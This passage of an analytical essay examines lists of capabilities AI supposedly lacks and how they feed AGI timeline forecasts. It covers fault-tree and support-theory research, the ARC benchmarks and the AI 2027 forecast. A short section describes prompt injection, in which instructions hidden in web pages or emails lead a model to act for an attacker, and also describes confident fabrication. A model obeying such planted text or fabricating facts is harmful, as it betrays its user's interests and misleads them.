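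A fault tree is a diagram that sorts all the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many belonged to each branch. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

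Other participants saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. Removing a branch from a diagram doesn't make cars any more reliable, so "all other problems" should have grown by whatever share people gave the missing branches when they could see them. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average estimates:

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What it became |
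|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students moved about 6 of the 39 percentage points they should have moved, and the second about 15 of 53. They spread the rest over the branches they could still see. In the first group, for instance, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

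The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics adjusted by about 16 of 38 points, a much larger share than the students who saw the same tree did. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so chance may explain part of the difference. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

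In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of all kinds less likely. This result is the closest parallel to listing missing capabilities, because a shorter list made the whole problem look smaller.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons. People may fail to think of causes the tree doesn't show. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under one of the remaining branches. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The evidence favoured the first two. If the same applies to gap lists, warning readers not to trust the author won't help much, because they still have to think of the missing entries themselves.

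These experiments compare one group's estimates with another's, not with repair records. They show that people judge inconsistently, but not that the full tree gave the right answers. Cars are also an easier case than human-level AI, because mechanics have seen many cars that would not start and nobody has seen human-level AI completed.

### Why naming an item makes it seem likelier

Support theory is a general account of this kind of inconsistency. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Let s(A) be the support for description A, roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

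P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Spelling out what A includes brings more evidence to mind, which raises s(A) and therefore the probability of A. That probability falls if B is spelled out instead. Suppose the named gaps on a list have a combined support of 4 and "something else" has a support of 1. A forecaster then gives "something else" a 20% chance of being the obstacle that holds AI up longest. If a colleague mentions two things it might include and its support rises to 2, the chance becomes 33%, although nothing about AI has changed.

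Doctors make the same error. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above", and put "none of the above" at 50% on average. The others saw a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The two figures should have matched, because "none of the above" on the short list covers the same illnesses as those four options on the long one. Doctors gave gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, a probability of 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

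Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for longer. These outcomes cover every possibility and are hard to overlook. Yet the average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. When medical students judged only whether such a patient would survive the hospital stay or die during it, the two averages added up to 99%. Redelmeier and colleagues concluded that people overrate the possibilities a question specifies relative to those it doesn't.

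A forecaster who works from a gap list can therefore give too little weight to obstacles the list omits and too much to those it names, so a long, detailed list can make AI look further away than a short summary of the same problems. In the heart attack study, for example, every group overestimated the frequencies reported in the medical literature. Adding entries does not reliably correct the neglect of omitted obstacles either. Later experimenters found that listing examples of a category can lower its judged probability if the examples are atypical.

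### Four obstacles that became prominent after 2020

Language models brought several problems to wide attention after 2020. In confident fabrication, often called hallucination, a model states something false, such as a citation of a nonexistent article, as fluently as it states a fact. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a model that reads the text for its user follows them. On long tasks, models lose track of the goal or repeat a step that has already failed. They also perform unevenly on tasks that people consider similar.

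The table compares these four with the lists from before 2020. The matches are judgements, based on what each author described under the heading.

| Obstacle | Lake and colleagues | Marcus | Russell | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident fabrication | No match | Trust, in part | No match | Partly |
| Prompt injection | No match | Trust, in part | No match | Partly |
| Losing track of long tasks | Planning combined with habit, in part | No match | Planning over long time scales | Yes |
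| Uneven ability across similar tasks | Learning-to-learn, in part | Transfer, engineering | No match | Yes |

Russell foresaw the trouble with long tasks, although he attributed it to planning. When Claude got stuck in a cave in Pokémon Red, its failure to notice that it was stuck seems to have mattered at least as much as poor planning. Still, anyone who took Russell's entry seriously in 2019 would have expected this kind of trouble.

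Marcus predicted uneven ability, since people cannot easily tell which tasks are close to a network's training examples. For example, a GPT-5.2 user who had lost some wireless earphones asked whether they could play a sound while shut in their case. The model correctly answered that they could not, then advised the user to open the case and take one out. One anecdote does not show how often this happens, but a later version of ChatGPT settled open conjectures, so it is hard to attribute such lapses to a general lack of ability.

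The other two matches are weaker. Marcus's entry on trust was about systems that are easy to fool, like the one shown the 3D-printed turtle. Language models fabricate references without anyone trying to fool them, because they have learned to produce plausible text and still do so when they lack the facts.

Prompt injection involves an attacker, as the turtle did, but the turtle made a system misjudge an object, whereas a successful injection makes a model work for somebody other than its user. This can happen only when a machine both reads strangers' text and follows instructions in plain language. A list of separate abilities can easily omit a fault that appears only when two of them are combined. Engineers have overlooked such combinations before. Slovic and colleagues cite the DC-10 airliner, which failed in several early flights because its designers had not realised that a loss of pressure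 in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

Marcus's list covers three of the four obstacles at least in part and Russell's covers one, while Lake and colleagues' ingredients are only loosely related to two. This count is probably generous, because a broad heading such as "trust" will match almost any later failure. A stricter test is whether a developer in 2019 could have read the entry and started work on a remedy. By that test, the lists anticipated the obstacle of long-term planning but not prompt injection.

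None of the lists includes the chips, text and fast models that Besiroglu considered necessary for reasoning training. Lacking these may have been a bigger obstacle than lacking any ability the lists left out.

### New gaps behind the old ones

This record is relevant to an objection to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in 2025. One of the forecasts behind it estimates when AI will master a set of tests, then adds time for a list of gaps between those tests and a superhuman coder. A critic objected that such methods had proved unreliable because people have poor intuitions about what a task requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has closed the original ones. The critic also saw no reason to accept the chosen list, which left out the most discussed gap, coming up with new ideas. Some skills, such as making judgements that depend heavily on context, may never appear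 on such a list because nobody can turn them into a test.

One of the scenario's authors replied that a superhuman coder does not seem to need much ability to produce new ideas, and that AI already had some. The author added that it was generally clearer with earlier tests that passing them would leave AI nowhere near superhuman coding or AGI. The author accepted the warning from history to some extent, since some people had once thought that a machine that mastered chess would have to be generally intelligent. Responding to a separate objection about research spending, the author agreed that the forecast should have a long tail and put their own 90th percentile after 2050.

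The claim that earlier tests were clearly insufficient is doubtful, because the Winograd Schema Challenge's designers misjudged theirs. But the reply is right that tests of programming are much closer to a programmer's work than chess is to general intelligence, so they should miss fewer of the abilities that the work requires. The objection therefore applies less to a forecast of superhuman coding than to one of human-level AI.

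Newly discovered gaps can also look more numerous and more stubborn than they are. In an online debate shortly before OpenAI released o3, a sceptic said that language models had made almost no progress since GPT-3 on innovation, reliability, solving problems that fit no familiar template, and making good use of extra time. An opponent answered that reliability and the use of time were both part of the ability to work independently for long periods, and that innovation might depend on it too.

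The opponent also argued that steady progress can look like none. In an invented example, four successive models are four, three, two and one standard deviations below the average person at innovation. Someone waiting for a striking new idea would see none from any of them, although the last is close to the human average. The 2026 results on open conjectures count against the sceptic's claim of almost no progress, but less against the worry about new ideas, because the model took its conjectures from existing mathematics.

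Unlisted gaps lengthen the wait more when gaps are closed one after another than when they are worked on in parallel. Adding four unlisted gaps to the four-gap example doubles the average wait from 40 to 80 years in sequence, but raises it only from 20.8 to 27.2 years in parallel.

The critic's scenario falls in between, because each hidden gap comes to light only after a listed one has closed. Researchers then face four separate chains of two gaps each, and closing them all takes 35.5 years on average. Hidden gaps affect forecasts of an early date most. The chance of closing every gap within ten years is 16% with four parallel gaps, 3% with eight, and 0.5% with the four chains. A complete list therefore matters much more to a forecaster who expects human-level AI soon than to one who expects it in 30 years, unless a common cause will close the hidden gaps too.

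### Entries that proved unnecessary

Lists can also include things that turn out to be unnecessary. The clearest example from before 2020 is built-in symbolic machinery, such as rules and sentence structures that programmers put into a system by hand. Marcus's entries on hierarchy and prior knowledge both point towards it, but both gaps closed without developers building sentence trees or physical laws into language models. Marcus was right that the networks lacked this machinery, but they could do the tasks without it.

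The logical forms and fact stores of the early Winograd programs proved unnecessary too. Transparency has also proved unnecessary, at least for writing software and proving theorems, although people may be unwilling to use AI for some tasks without it.

Unnecessary entries make a forecast too late, just as hidden gaps make it too early. If two of the four gaps in the example are unnecessary, the average wait falls from 40 to 20 years in sequence and from 20.8 to 15 years in parallel. One hidden gap and one unnecessary entry would cancel out if both took equally long, but they may not. People discover a hidden gap when a system fails, but they may think an entry is necessary until somebody succeeds without it.

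Defenders of symbolic AI reply that developers did add the symbolic machinery, as tools. A current assistant can write a short program, run it and read the result, query a database, or pass a proof to a checker such as Lean. These tools all use explicit symbols and rules. Marcus's small networks of 1997 could not copy the number 15, but a single line of code can copy any number. The defenders argue that when a model writes and runs that line, a symbolic program does the copying.

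They have a strong case for exact calculation and formal proof, both of which the 2026 test on open conjectures used. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a coding test without outside tools, which also fits their view, though this is weak evidence. Their case is much weaker for language, because GPT-3 resolved most of the Winograd pronouns without any tools.

The dispute matters less for forecasting than for deciding who was right about the mind. Programming languages, databases and proof checkers all existed in 2018. If they are the missing machinery, the entry required no conceptual breakthrough, only a model that could write code well enough to use them. A forecaster who expected symbolic machinery to add a long delay was therefore wrong, whether these tools count as the machinery or the machinery was unnecessary. But even if it was unnecessary for what AI has achieved so far, closing the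 remaining gaps might still require symbolic machinery inside the model itself.

### Estimating how many entries are missing

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have not seen, and in principle it could be used on gap lists. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second sample and see how many carry a mark. If the first catch has n₁ fish, the second has n₂, and m of those are marked, the estimated total is

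N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

This method is called capture-recapture. Suppose one author lists ten gaps, another independently lists eight, and four are on both lists. The second author found four of the first author's ten, or 40%. If those ten are typical, the second author's eight gaps are also about 40% of all gaps, so the total is about 20. The two lists contain 14 different gaps between them, which leaves about six that neither author noticed.

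The calculation fails if the authors have read each other's work. Suppose there are 20 gaps, and the second author replaces two original entries with two borrowed from the first list. Six entries now overlap, and the formula gives a total of 13.3. The lists contain 12 different gaps, so only about one seems to be missing when eight are. If the authors avoid repeating each other, the estimate is too high. With an overlap of two, it would be 40.

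Real lists are hard to use this way, even setting aside whether their writers had read each other's work, because the estimate depends on which entries count as matches. Lake and colleagues list seven gaps and Marcus lists ten. Only causality is clearly on both lists, which gives an estimate of 70 gaps in total. Matching compositionality with hierarchy, and learning-to-learn with data, brings the matches to three and lowers the estimate to 23. Both lists also come from people trained to study human thinking, who are likely to notice and miss the same kinds of gap even if they work independently.

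The formula also assumes that every gap is equally easy to notice. In practice, most lists include the obvious gaps and few include the obscure ones, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. Some gaps are so hard to foresee that no author had a realistic chance of listing them. For example, someone who had never used a machine that takes instructions in plain text would hardly have thought of prompt injection, so comparing more lists from 2018 would not have revealed it.

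## When a gap counts as closed

Anyone who keeps a list of missing capabilities must decide what AI has to do for an entry to count as closed. If they decide this only after seeing what AI can do, the list can stay long no matter how much AI improves.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a capability as intelligence once machines have it. Pamela McCorduck noticed it while writing *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field. She says that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking" (quoted in Krašovec, 2025, *The AI effect today*).

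The best-known saying about the effect is "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", which people attribute to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In *CV*, a page on his website, Tesler writes that what he actually said, in about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation describes a harmless process in which solved problems in AI research become ordinary engineering. Tesler was describing people who define humanity partly by its intelligence and therefore conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

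According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Alan Turing thought that people are less inclined to see intelligence in a machine whose behaviour they can explain and predict. That was one reason he wanted ordinary people, not experts on machines, to judge his test of whether a computer can pass for a person in conversation.

Krašovec argues instead that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they find it hard to attribute one to something without the other. When a machine behaves intelligently but seems to lack self-awareness, they resolve the conflict by denying that it is intelligent. He offers no experiment to support this. But Turing's explanation alone doesn't easily account for why many people deny that language models are intelligent, since nobody can trace how these models reach an answer.

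### Experiments on shifting standards

Psychologists have tested a related idea, that news about AI changes what people consider essential to being human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes work by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin at Stanford. They listed 20 human attributes, ten of which AI shares to some extent, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, such as having a personality, being moral and having relationships, seemed distinctive to humans. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division, as respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but by a small margin on the shared ones and a large margin on the others.

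In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article, half about advances in AI and half about the remarkable features of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. In a later experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Santoro and Monin report nearly 5,000 participants across four experiments in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

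They had also predicted that people would rate the shared attributes as less essential, but people did not. Participants who had just read about machines using logic still considered logic as essential as before. The experiments therefore support only half of what McCorduck described, because people gave more weight to what machines still lacked but did not dismiss what machines had gained. The question was also about being human rather than intelligent, and few people would call a sense of humour a test of intelligence. The experiments took place before ChatGPT became widely known, so people who now use such systems every day may react differently.

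*Moving the Goal Posts* found the same pattern in judgements of art. In an experiment, people who had first evaluated an AI-made sculpture gave more weight to criteria that hardly apply to AI when they then rated a human-made one. Art discussions on Reddit and reviews on Artnet also shifted toward such criteria after ChatGPT's release. The experiment is better evidence than the discussions and reviews, because much else changed in the art world over the same period.

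### A list that never gets shorter

Suppose a list starts with ten gaps. AI closes two a year, and each year the list's keeper crosses those two off and adds two new ones. After five years AI has closed ten gaps, but the list still has ten entries. In general, the length after some time is

L = L₀ + A − C,

where L₀ is the original length, A the number of entries added and C the number closed. A forecaster who looks only at L sees no progress whenever A equals C, whether both are zero or both are fifty.

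A forecaster who kept every entry, with the dates it was added and closed, would know that ten of 20 had closed in five years. At that pace the other ten would close in five more years, if no new ones were added. If people keep adding two a year, the list will never get shorter. The forecast therefore depends on where the new entries come from. Some may be gaps that existed from the start, in which case the original list was too short. People may have added others only because the old entries had closed.

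Dropping closed entries also hides mistakes. If the keeper removes each gap once AI closes it, the list no longer includes the supposedly deep obstacles that lasted only two years, so the keeper seems to have been right every time.

This can happen without any intention to mislead. Marcus's 2018 list has ten limits, three of which AI has closed. If someone replaced those three with other real problems, namely confident fabrication, prompt injection and losing track of long tasks, the list would have ten again. A reader who compared only the lengths of the two lists would miss that AI systems had learned to combine information from several sentences and draw on background knowledge. The 2016 survey is easier to score because its 32 milestones have not changed.

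### When a test deserves to be dropped

The charge of moving the goalposts can be unfair, because a machine can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to detect. The designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge concluded that their test of common sense had this flaw. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives chess as an older example. Researchers had argued that serious progress on such a complex game would produce many insights and that the techniques would be useful for real-world problems. Neither happened to the extent they expected. People who stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence were responding to that evidence.

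A test can be good for people and bad for machines. Suppose that 95% of those who have an ability pass a certain test, and only 5% of those who lack it do. If the chance that a person has the ability was 50% beforehand, it is 95% after a pass. Now suppose that machines without the ability can often pass by a route closed to people, such as memorising millions of similar problems, so that 60% of them pass. The same calculation for a machine is

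0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) = 0.61.

Passing a test that would be nearly conclusive evidence of a capability in a person is therefore only weak evidence of it in a machine. People may not correct for this on their own. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that people judge AI by the task features that matter for humans, but a task that is hard for people need not be hard for a computer.

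*AI Evaluation* (2014) argues that AI research set out to build intelligent machines but mostly tests whether machines do particular tasks well, so it keeps producing systems that solve the tasks without being intelligent. The paper recommends testing specialised systems on tasks and general systems on abilities. A list of missing capabilities is about general systems, so "plays chess" is a poor entry and "can plan in an unfamiliar situation" is a better one, though it is much harder to check.

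*Summits and Goalposts* calls such cases false summits and considers the usual complaint about moved goalposts "too quick". A climber who reaches what looked like the top and then sees higher ground has not changed the destination. The comparison fits only if the climber was aiming for the top of the mountain all along. For a gap list, this means distinguishing necessary abilities from sufficient ones. An author who said only that AGI needs common sense can consistently add further requirements after machines acquire it. But if the author said that only a generally intelligent machine could pass a certain test, a narrow machine that passes it proves the claim wrong.

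### Three versions of one benchmark

The ARC benchmarks are a public, dated record of a changing standard. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, introduced the first in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. In his test, the solver sees a few coloured grids, each with its correct transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers should not help, and the puzzles assume only basic knowledge of concepts such as objects and counting.

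Language models did badly on this first version for about five years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and released version 2 in March 2025. It designed the new puzzles to resist programs that try huge numbers of candidate rules, because such programs had solved many of the old puzzles. Reasoning models scored in the single digits at first, but the best passed 50% by the end of the year.

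Version 3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that players get no instructions and have to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. The best model at release scored below 1%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (the software that connects a model to the game).

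ARC Prize's Standard harness treats all models alike. Between moves a model keeps only the visible notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The table gives Astra's scores with different amounts of reasoning:

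| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

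OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claimed that the official harness understated what Sol could do. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter seems the better guide to whether a gap has closed, since a person playing the game does not forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

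ARC Prize also compared Astra with people. Before the release, it had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra, in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games, but this result contradicted that expectation after about six months.

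ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. When it launched version 3, it wrote that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world lacks. ARC Prize's next benchmark may test whether AI can improve itself or innovate without a set goal.

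ARC Prize has therefore kept its definition and changed its tests, and it announced the limits of version 3 before anyone did well on it. That is a good defence against the charge of moving the goalposts. But it designs each version to be hard for current AI, so there will nearly always be an ARC benchmark that AI fails, and that isn't evidence that AGI is far away. How long each version lasts is more informative. Version 1 lasted five years, version 2 lasted less than one before the best models solved half of it, and version 3 lasted about six months. Three versions of different difficulty don't establish a trend, but they show that AI may not take long to do well on a new one.

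### Whether AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, a month before the release of version 3, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, and David Danks of the University of Virginia argued in a *Nature* comment that current AI already has general intelligence. The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes the main steps of their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They informally define a general intelligence as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. They say that there is no exact threshold, but that people recognise clear cases. They also say that people infer intelligence in each other from behaviour and conversation, without looking inside anyone's head, so the same evidence should count for machines.

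In the University of California's account of the comment, Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy, as in Turing's test. The middle tier is expert performance, including gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his colleagues argue that leading language models meet the lower two, and that requiring the third would ask more of machines than we ask of almost any human.

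They apply the same reasoning to other common objections. They argue that intelligence does not require autonomy, so a model can be intelligent even if it acts only when a user prompts it. The Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when asked. Intelligence does not require a body either, since people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it answered questions well over the radio. They compare a model's need for far more data than a child to the case of two chess masters who play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one.

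Several philosophers replied in the comments under the Daily Nous post. Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour alone is not enough to infer intelligence. A large enough look-up table, which stores a reply to every possible input, could behave as well as a person and have no intelligence at all. When people hear a sensible answer from another person, they infer intelligence partly because they know that a human brain produced the answer. His argument has the same structure as the calculation of 95% and 61%. The look-up table example shows that good answers do not prove intelligence, but the table would be too large to build, and language models answer questions that nobody has asked before. The weight of the behavioural evidence therefore depends on how likely it is that an unintelligent process could produce the behaviour, and Maudlin thinks that language models are such a process.

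Daniel Story found the comment inconsistent because it defines general intelligence by what humans can do, which includes moving and handling objects, but calls it a human-centred bias to require a body. Will Conner, who stressed that he is no expert, thought that a generally intelligent system might have to form new goals in new situations, and that the comment denies this without argument when it makes the comparison with Delphi. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term with its own history and definitions.

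Elisa Freschi replies that a child who learns a language from few examples recognises patterns, whereas a language model depends on sheer quantity of data. In their comment, Chen and his colleagues treat efficiency in learning as irrelevant once a system has the ability, which also conflicts with Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning. People who agree on every test result can therefore still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

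The importance of the four open entries on Marcus's list depends on the same choice. Chen and his colleagues could set aside transparency, trust and engineering, because nobody can fully explain how a human brain reaches an answer or guarantee that a person will not make mistakes. Stability is harder to dismiss, because people keep learning as the world changes.

A month after the comment appeared, the best models scored below 1% on version 3 of the ARC benchmark, whose games ordinary people could solve. This counts against the claim as it stood in February, because working out an unfamiliar game is a cognitive task and the evidence in the lower two tiers had not revealed the weakness. By September, this objection mostly no longer applied.

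### Telling a correction from a shifted goalpost

An objection to a result is more credible if the critic stated the criterion beforehand. Hofstadter warned about the Winograd test years before the high scores, so he could dismiss them without changing his mind. Krašovec is wrong to say that such denials always come afterwards. A late objection can also be fair if others can verify it. For example, if the answers to a test were in a model's training text, the result is doubtful no matter when somebody discovers this.

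Another question is whether people would pass the new test under the same conditions. All three ARC versions meet this requirement. A benchmark for open-ended innovation might not, because most people never make an important discovery. It could still be very useful for predicting how AI will affect science, but it would not measure the distance to human-level AI. The comparison also has to specify which people. The median member of the public, the best expert in each field and all experts together are three different standards, and people who switch between them in a debate can keep arguing long after AI has met the first.

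A criterion should also predict something outside the test. If systems that pass it go on to do real work better than systems that fail it, it belongs on a gap list even if nobody thought of it beforehand. GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC score was a poor predictor in this sense. OpenAI says that when Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, it had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and beaten the game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI had an interest in making the benchmark look misleading, but the independent test on 100 conjectures that August also showed that a version of Sol could do original mathematics.

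A criterion can predict failure in one kind of work and not in another. A system that acts only when a user prompts it can prove theorems, but it could not run a business for a year without instructions. Autonomy is therefore a gap for a forecast of when AI will run a business on its own, but not for a forecast about mathematics.

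## Gap lists in forecasts made since 2025

Several forecasters since 2025 have turned a list of missing capabilities into a date, a step that Lake and colleagues, Marcus and Russell left to their readers. They assign a number to each gap, or to how fast gaps close, so critics can check each assumption separately.

### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

The most detailed of these forecasts, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. It was produced with the forecasting company FutureSearch and estimates when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. It defines this as an AI that can do all the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. In addition, 5% of the company's computing budget must be enough to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as the company has research engineers. The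 definition leaves out deciding what to research, so it is much narrower than human-level AI.

Lifland and Jurkovic's preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks that a program can score, such as making a piece of code run faster. The median score for human experts is 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In early 2025 the best model scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the highest-scoring one. Lifland and Jurkovic set the starting point at a score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts. Lifland gave an 80% chance that AI would reach it between September 2025 and January 2031, and Jurkovic gave the same chance to a period ending in November 2026.

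A system with that score would still lack several things an engineer needs. The table gives the forecasters' median estimates, in months of progress at the pace of 2024.

| Gap | What AI must do to close it | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long software projects with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Do the same in files totalling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
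| Feedback loops | Do it without the tests, from a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Work on the exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Reach the required price and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Overcome anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

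Each milestone includes all those above it, so AI has to pass them in order and the forecasters can add up the time between them. This is better than adding estimates for separate problems, because each estimate covers only the extra time needed once the earlier gaps have closed. For instance, the forecasters allow only one or two months for parallel projects because these need many of the same skills as long projects in large codebases. But the forecasters had to imagine a system that had passed several milestones no AI had reached, and Kaufman conceded that people find this hard.

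The ranges around these medians are very wide. For feedback loops, Lifland's 80% range runs from 0.8 to 45 months. He and Jurkovic used lognormal distributions for most of the gaps. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, and a small chance of very long waits pulls the average far above the median. Lifland's medians for the six gaps after time horizon add up to 24.5 months, but the averages implied by his ranges add up to about 68 months.

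The simulation also assumes that the gaps are correlated, so when one takes long to close, the others tend to as well. If Lifland's six gaps were perfectly correlated, the 80% range for the total time to close them would run from four months to more than twelve years. Such correlation makes both very early and very late dates more likely, but it doesn't shorten the average wait, as a common cause that closed several gaps at once would.

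The simulation then shortens the wait, because the forecasters expected AI to speed up AI research. By the time a superhuman coder exists, Lifland thought, it would make progress in algorithms 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic thought 5.5 times. These were the resulting medians, with 80% ranges in brackets:

| Forecast of April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model alone | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
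| After adjusting for other factors | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

### Where the months came from

The estimate for feedback loops shows how much judgement went into each number. On RE-Bench, an AI can try many solutions and keep the one with the best score, but most real work has no such score. Lifland guessed that losing this help would set progress back by one to 18 months. He multiplied this range by two to ten, because many real tasks are much harder to evaluate than those in RE-Bench, and then by 10 to 50%, because he expected AI to have closed most of this gap on the way to the earlier milestones. He asked the language model o3-mini to combine the three ranges, and kept its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed roughly right.

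Treating the three as independent lognormal ranges gives 0.7 to 27 months, with a median of 4.2 instead of 6. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses. Jurkovic's written steps give 6 to 12 months, but his median is 3. He thought training on tasks that are easy to check might carry over to tasks that are not.

FutureSearch accepted the gap list but disagreed with the numbers. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, Schwarz calls feedback loops the biggest disagreement. He argues that if a task takes a person six months, researchers would probably need about as long to produce training examples or check an AI's results. He also doubts that changing 20,000 lines in a huge codebase is just a larger version of changing a few hundred. FutureSearch expected the price of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, while the other forecasters started from a trend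 of about fiftyfold.

*Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025) adds obstacles that are not on the list. Experiments can take weeks or months no matter how fast the code is written, a company may prioritize consumer products over automating its own research, and governments have more time to intervene if progress is slower.

All the forecasters used the same seven gaps, but their totals differ by a factor of 2.3. The difference comes entirely from their disagreement about how hard each gap is to close.

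The last row allows for unlisted gaps, which Lake and colleagues acknowledged but didn't estimate. It makes up 9% of Jurkovic's total, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's. FutureSearch named one candidate, the difficulty of dividing work and communicating among many AI agents. Support theory predicts that people take a possibility more seriously when it is named, which may partly explain FutureSearch's larger allowance, although its estimates for most other gaps were higher too. In the fault-tree experiments, people who saw an incomplete list left far too little room for what was missing. Nobody can check whether 9% or 20% is enough until a superhuman coder exists.

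### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

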